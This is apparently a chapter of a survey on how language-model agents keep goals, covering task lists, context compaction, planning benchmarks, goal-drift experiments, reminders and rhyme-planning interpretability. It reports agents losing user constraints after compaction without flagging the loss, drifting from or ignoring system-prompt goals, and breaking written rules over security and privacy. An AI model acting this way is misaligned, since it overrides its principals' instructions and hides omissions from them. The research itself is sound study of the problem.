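### Task lists and goal stacks

| Operation | Goal stack in a classical program | Task list in a language model's text |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | The program adds every unmet precondition of the chosen action | The model writes the steps that seem likely, and may omit a necessary one |
| Ordering | The program works only on the top item | The model usually takes the next unfinished item, but can work on any of them |
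| Completing | The program tests the goal against its model of the world | The model writes "done", and may do so too early |
| Removing | The program deletes an item that has passed the test | A finished item may stay in the text, and an unfinished one may disappear |

Code enforces all four operations on the stack, but training and the wording of the instructions only make it likely that an agent will carry them out on the list. This freedom can help, because an agent facing the Sussman anomaly could stop halfway through one item and turn to another.

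Developers can add code to enforce some of the operations. *PARC* (2025), a coding agent, has a planner that writes a list of tasks with the user. A separate worker carries out each task in its own context, without material from the other tasks. Many agents also check the result before they accept a task as complete. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a plan does not guarantee reliable execution, and that a final check may come after much wasted work.

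*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) adds a layer that keeps an explicit record of the task's state. In a matched comparison on long computer-use tasks, it improved results in all eight domains. The layer also limits how much text the model handles at once and includes an independent auditor, so the record may not be the only cause of the improvement.

A more direct experiment gives much weaker evidence. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, built a game-playing agent in which ordinary code stores the plan and supplies its steps. Switching off this store raised the agent's rate of abandoning the plan from 0% to 100%. But with the store off, the program worked out the plan only for scoring and never showed it to the agent, so the result may show little more than that an agent does not follow a plan it cannot read. The 100% figure comes from two runs of one game, and the agent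 did not complete a level in any of the project's 52 valid runs.

### When a summary drops the goal

Long tasks produce more text than a context can hold, and models often use that text less effectively long before the context is full. Agents therefore replace the accumulated text with a shorter version, a process called compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that the model receives only the shorter version in later steps. If that version omits a goal, the goal has no further effect unless something else in the text implies it.

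*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) measured these losses in two settings. In a programming test, agents received three rules against cheating. The first summary dropped about one of the three on average, even though its prompt asked the model to keep the user's constraints. Later summaries lost more, since each started from the one before. In 44 real sessions, compaction preserved about 81% of 269 constraints. It dropped instructions about how to work, or what to avoid, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can often recover what it was asked to build from the files it has already written, but finished code may not show that the user had forbidden a particular method.

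Repeated summaries can lose more information. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) placed 20 unusual project constraints in an 88-turn conversation, including a client's veto of a particular database. After three rounds of compaction, 46% survived, equivalent to keeping about 77% in each round. The model went back to standard choices without indicating that anything was missing.

These losses resemble the deletion test for an explicit goal, because losing the item changes the behaviour. They differ from human forgetting in Altmann and Trafton's model, where a goal fades but a suitable cue can bring it back.

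### Language models on classical planning problems

Classical planning problems test whether a model can work out the steps to a goal it has been given. *PlanBench* (2022) includes such problems from the blocks world, and GPT-4 failed most of them. *PlanBench* concluded that the language models of the time were ineffective at reasoning about actions and change.

They also used a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which gives the actions and relations unrelated names. Renaming does not affect a planner such as Fast Downward, which uses only the form of the problem, but a language model may rely on what it has learned about words such as "stack" and "block". *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) tested OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. With an example in the prompt, o1 solved 247 of 600 renamed problems. With random strings as names and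 no example, it solved 224 of 600. Fast Downward solved all 600 in both cases, and o1 took over 300 times as long on average.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set much harder problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains. The blocks-world tasks had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. Each model had one attempt and no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The planners used for comparison had 30 minutes per task. A 2026 revision of the paper added Gemini 3.1 Pro.

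| System | Tasks solved, of 360 | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a 2023 competition winner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Results varied widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks about collecting spanners, compared with LAMA's 15, but only 16 of the tasks about planetary rovers, compared with LAMA's 34. The models need far more computing power than a planner running on a single processor, and they cannot guarantee a correct plan.

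Even with random names, a model may draw on memory of similar problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains, including the blocks world and Sokoban, from their structure. But it solved seven fewer tasks with random names both in those four domains (97, down from 104) and in the four it never recognised (134, down from 141). Recognition therefore does not seem to explain its success with random names.

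In the blocks world, the model often moves every block to the table and then builds the required towers from the bottom up. This strategy avoids the Sussman anomaly because the model never covers a block that it still has to move, but it wastes moves when part of a tower is already in place.

In these tests, a single network with fixed weights pursued hundreds of different goals, so the strongest models pass the changed-goal test for planning problems of this kind. But they received every goal in writing and could write down subgoals while reasoning. The results therefore show that a network can plan well without a built-in goal stack, but not that it can plan without explicit goals.

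### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi tests whether a model can keep its place through a long series of nested subgoals. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple gave it and three other puzzles to reasoning models. According to the summary in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the models handled the first moves but deteriorated sharply beyond about eight disks, breaking rules or repeating positions. They also wrote less reasoning on problems beyond their limit. The Apple researchers interpreted these results as a breakdown in reasoning.

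Some critics blamed the length of the answer. Eight disks need 255 moves, and a model that gets each move right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would complete all 255 only 8% of the time. Programs also usually pick each token partly at random, so a long answer has many chances to go wrong. The Apple researchers tested the effect of this randomness by making DeepSeek-R1 always produce its most likely token. It collapsed at eight disks, whereas with random choice it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk problems and collapsed at nine. They add that models also failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

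*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi takes many moves but hardly any search, so a model may make 100 correct moves in it and still fail a shorter puzzle that needs more search. In preliminary tests, several models were highly accurate when asked for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves.

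This shows that the models could produce the method, which is a standard programming exercise and was probably in their training data. It does not show that they could keep track of the waiting goals, because the model only writes a recursive program, and the computer that runs it keeps the unfinished calls on a stack without error.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) took a different approach to the 20-disk puzzle, which needs 1,048,575 moves. It gave each move to a separate call to a model, discarded replies that showed signs of trouble, and repeated the call until one answer led the others by *k* votes. In a simplified case, each reply is right with probability *p*, replies are independent, and there is only one possible wrong answer. The chance that the wrong answer wins is then

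1 / (1 + (*p* / (1 − *p*))ᵏ).

With *p* = 0.99, the chance of a perfect run over all the moves is about 34% with a lead of three votes and about 99% with a lead of four. Real errors are not fully independent, which is one reason to discard suspect replies.

The system completed the task without an error, so a long task can succeed even when single steps are unreliable. But no call had to hold a goal for more than one move, so the result is better evidence that a system can correct errors than that it can keep a goal over many moves.

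### Drift while the goal is still in view

An agent can also stray from a goal that remains in its context. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this goal drift in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the context, told an agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News reports and emails then argued for the other goal without ordering a change. The researchers measured

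drift = *φ*_b − *φ*_e,

where *φ*_e is the share of the available money that the agent put into stocks suited to its goal, and *φ*_b is the share without any pressure. They counted negative values as zero. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, drift is 0.2.

When the prompt simply stated the goal, drift across four models ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 if it was low emissions. A stronger prompt, which said this was the agent's only goal and told it to ignore the other goal, reduced drift significantly in every case.

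The agents had more difficulty returning to a goal. In a second experiment, the researchers prompted them to pursue profit temporarily and then switch to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, though it sometimes failed to sell all its old stocks. When asked at the end what its goal was, GPT-4o mini usually named one that conflicted with the instructions still in its context.

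To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Drift was much lower for most models, so distance from the instruction explained little of it. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these replies, which suggests that agents imitate their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. If it is right, a record of past actions in the context works somewhat like a habit and can outweigh the goal, as practice did in the overtrained rats.

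Newer models drift less from their goals, but they can pick up drift from another model. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift over 30 steps in models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then had these models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Several continued the drift, and others named the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 kept to its goal consistently across the experiments. The inherited drift was weaker when the task was to order a queue of hospital patients.

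Menon and colleagues also tested whether models would follow a changed goal. After 15 steps of profit-seeking, they rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually switched. Unlike a STRIPS planner, a language model has to infer its current goal from the whole text, and a long record of profit-seeking is evidence for the old one.

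Training can also supply a competing goal. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a written rule and 12 programming requests. In one setting, the rule favoured speed over a security check, while comments in the code contained arguments for security. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but by the ninth request it was breaking the rule in all ten runs. It did not drift to a similar degree when the rule favoured security and the comments contained arguments for speed. Two other models rarely broke either rule, but one of them, Grok Code Fast 1, broke a privacy rule in another setting when comments contained arguments for more useful data.

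In GPT-5 mini, a preference for security that training had spread through the weights seems to have overridden a written goal. Deleting the written goal takes a second, but removing the preference would probably require further training. The experiment covers three pairs of values in small codebases, and the forced choices are somewhat artificial.

### Whether reminders help

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tested reminders on three open models that played customers in simulated conversations with a shop or an airline. They repeated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. To measure drift, they compared the probabilities *q* that the model gave to possible next tokens with the probabilities *p* from GPT-4.1, which also had the goal:

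*D* = Σ *q*(*y*) log(*q*(*y*) / *p*(*y*)), summed over every possible token *y*.

If the two models agree exactly, *D* is 0. Without reminders, *D* did not keep growing but settled around a level that depended on the model. To estimate this level, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next,

*D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ = *a* + *bD*ₜ,

which predicts no change at *D* = −*a*/*b*. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, reminders lowered the level from 20.4 to 17.6, or by 14%. Another model's ratings for how well the replies fitted the goal rose by 0.2 to 0.6 points on a five-point scale.

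Reminders therefore only partly helped these models, and in some cases drift resumed afterwards. The measure also has a weakness, because a model can differ from GPT-4.1 in style while still pursuing the customer's goal. The conversations were short and the models small, so the effect may be larger or smaller for stronger agents on long tasks.

A reminder also needs a reliable source. If an agent writes its own reminder from a compacted context, it can repeat only what the summary kept. A program that stores the user's original words outside the context can put them back after every compaction. This guarantees that the goal is in the text, though the model may still not follow it.

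### A rhyme chosen in advance

A language model can also form a target that appears nowhere in its text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They approximated parts of the model's computation with features, which are components that often respond to a recognisable concept. They traced how these features influence one another, then tested their findings by changing the corresponding activations in the original model.

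One prompt contained the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. A system that predicts one token at a time could have waited until the end of the line to choose the rhyme, and Anthropic reports that its researchers had expected little forethought.

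These features also affected the words in between. The "rabbit" features helped to produce "like", which leads naturally to a comparison with an animal. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a line leading to "habit". In another poem, the second line originally ended in "night". When the researchers added a feature for "green" at the line break, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" instead. Across 25 poems, the model ended its line with the word the researchers had added 70% of the time.

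The target resembles an objective in that the model forms it before acting, it shapes the steps that lead up to it, and replacing it redirects those steps without changing the weights. It fits the definition of an explicit goal, although it is a pattern of activity rather than a written item. It is also a subgoal, because the word "rabbit" matters only as a way to complete the rhyming couplet requested in the prompt.

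This kind of planning is much weaker than an intention that an agent maintains. The features were active only at the line break, and changing them at other positions had no effect on the final word. Later words depend on what the network computed at the line break. The experiment does not show that the model checks whether it has produced the rhyme or tries again if it has not. A stronger test would force an awkward word into the middle of the line and see whether the model still ended the line with "rabbit".

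Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan ahead, or their method may miss some of its plans. They say the method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. The experiment shows that a language model can hold an unwritten target for the length of a line. A single couplet is too short to test whether an objective could last through a long task, where it would have to persist or form again over thousands of tokens.
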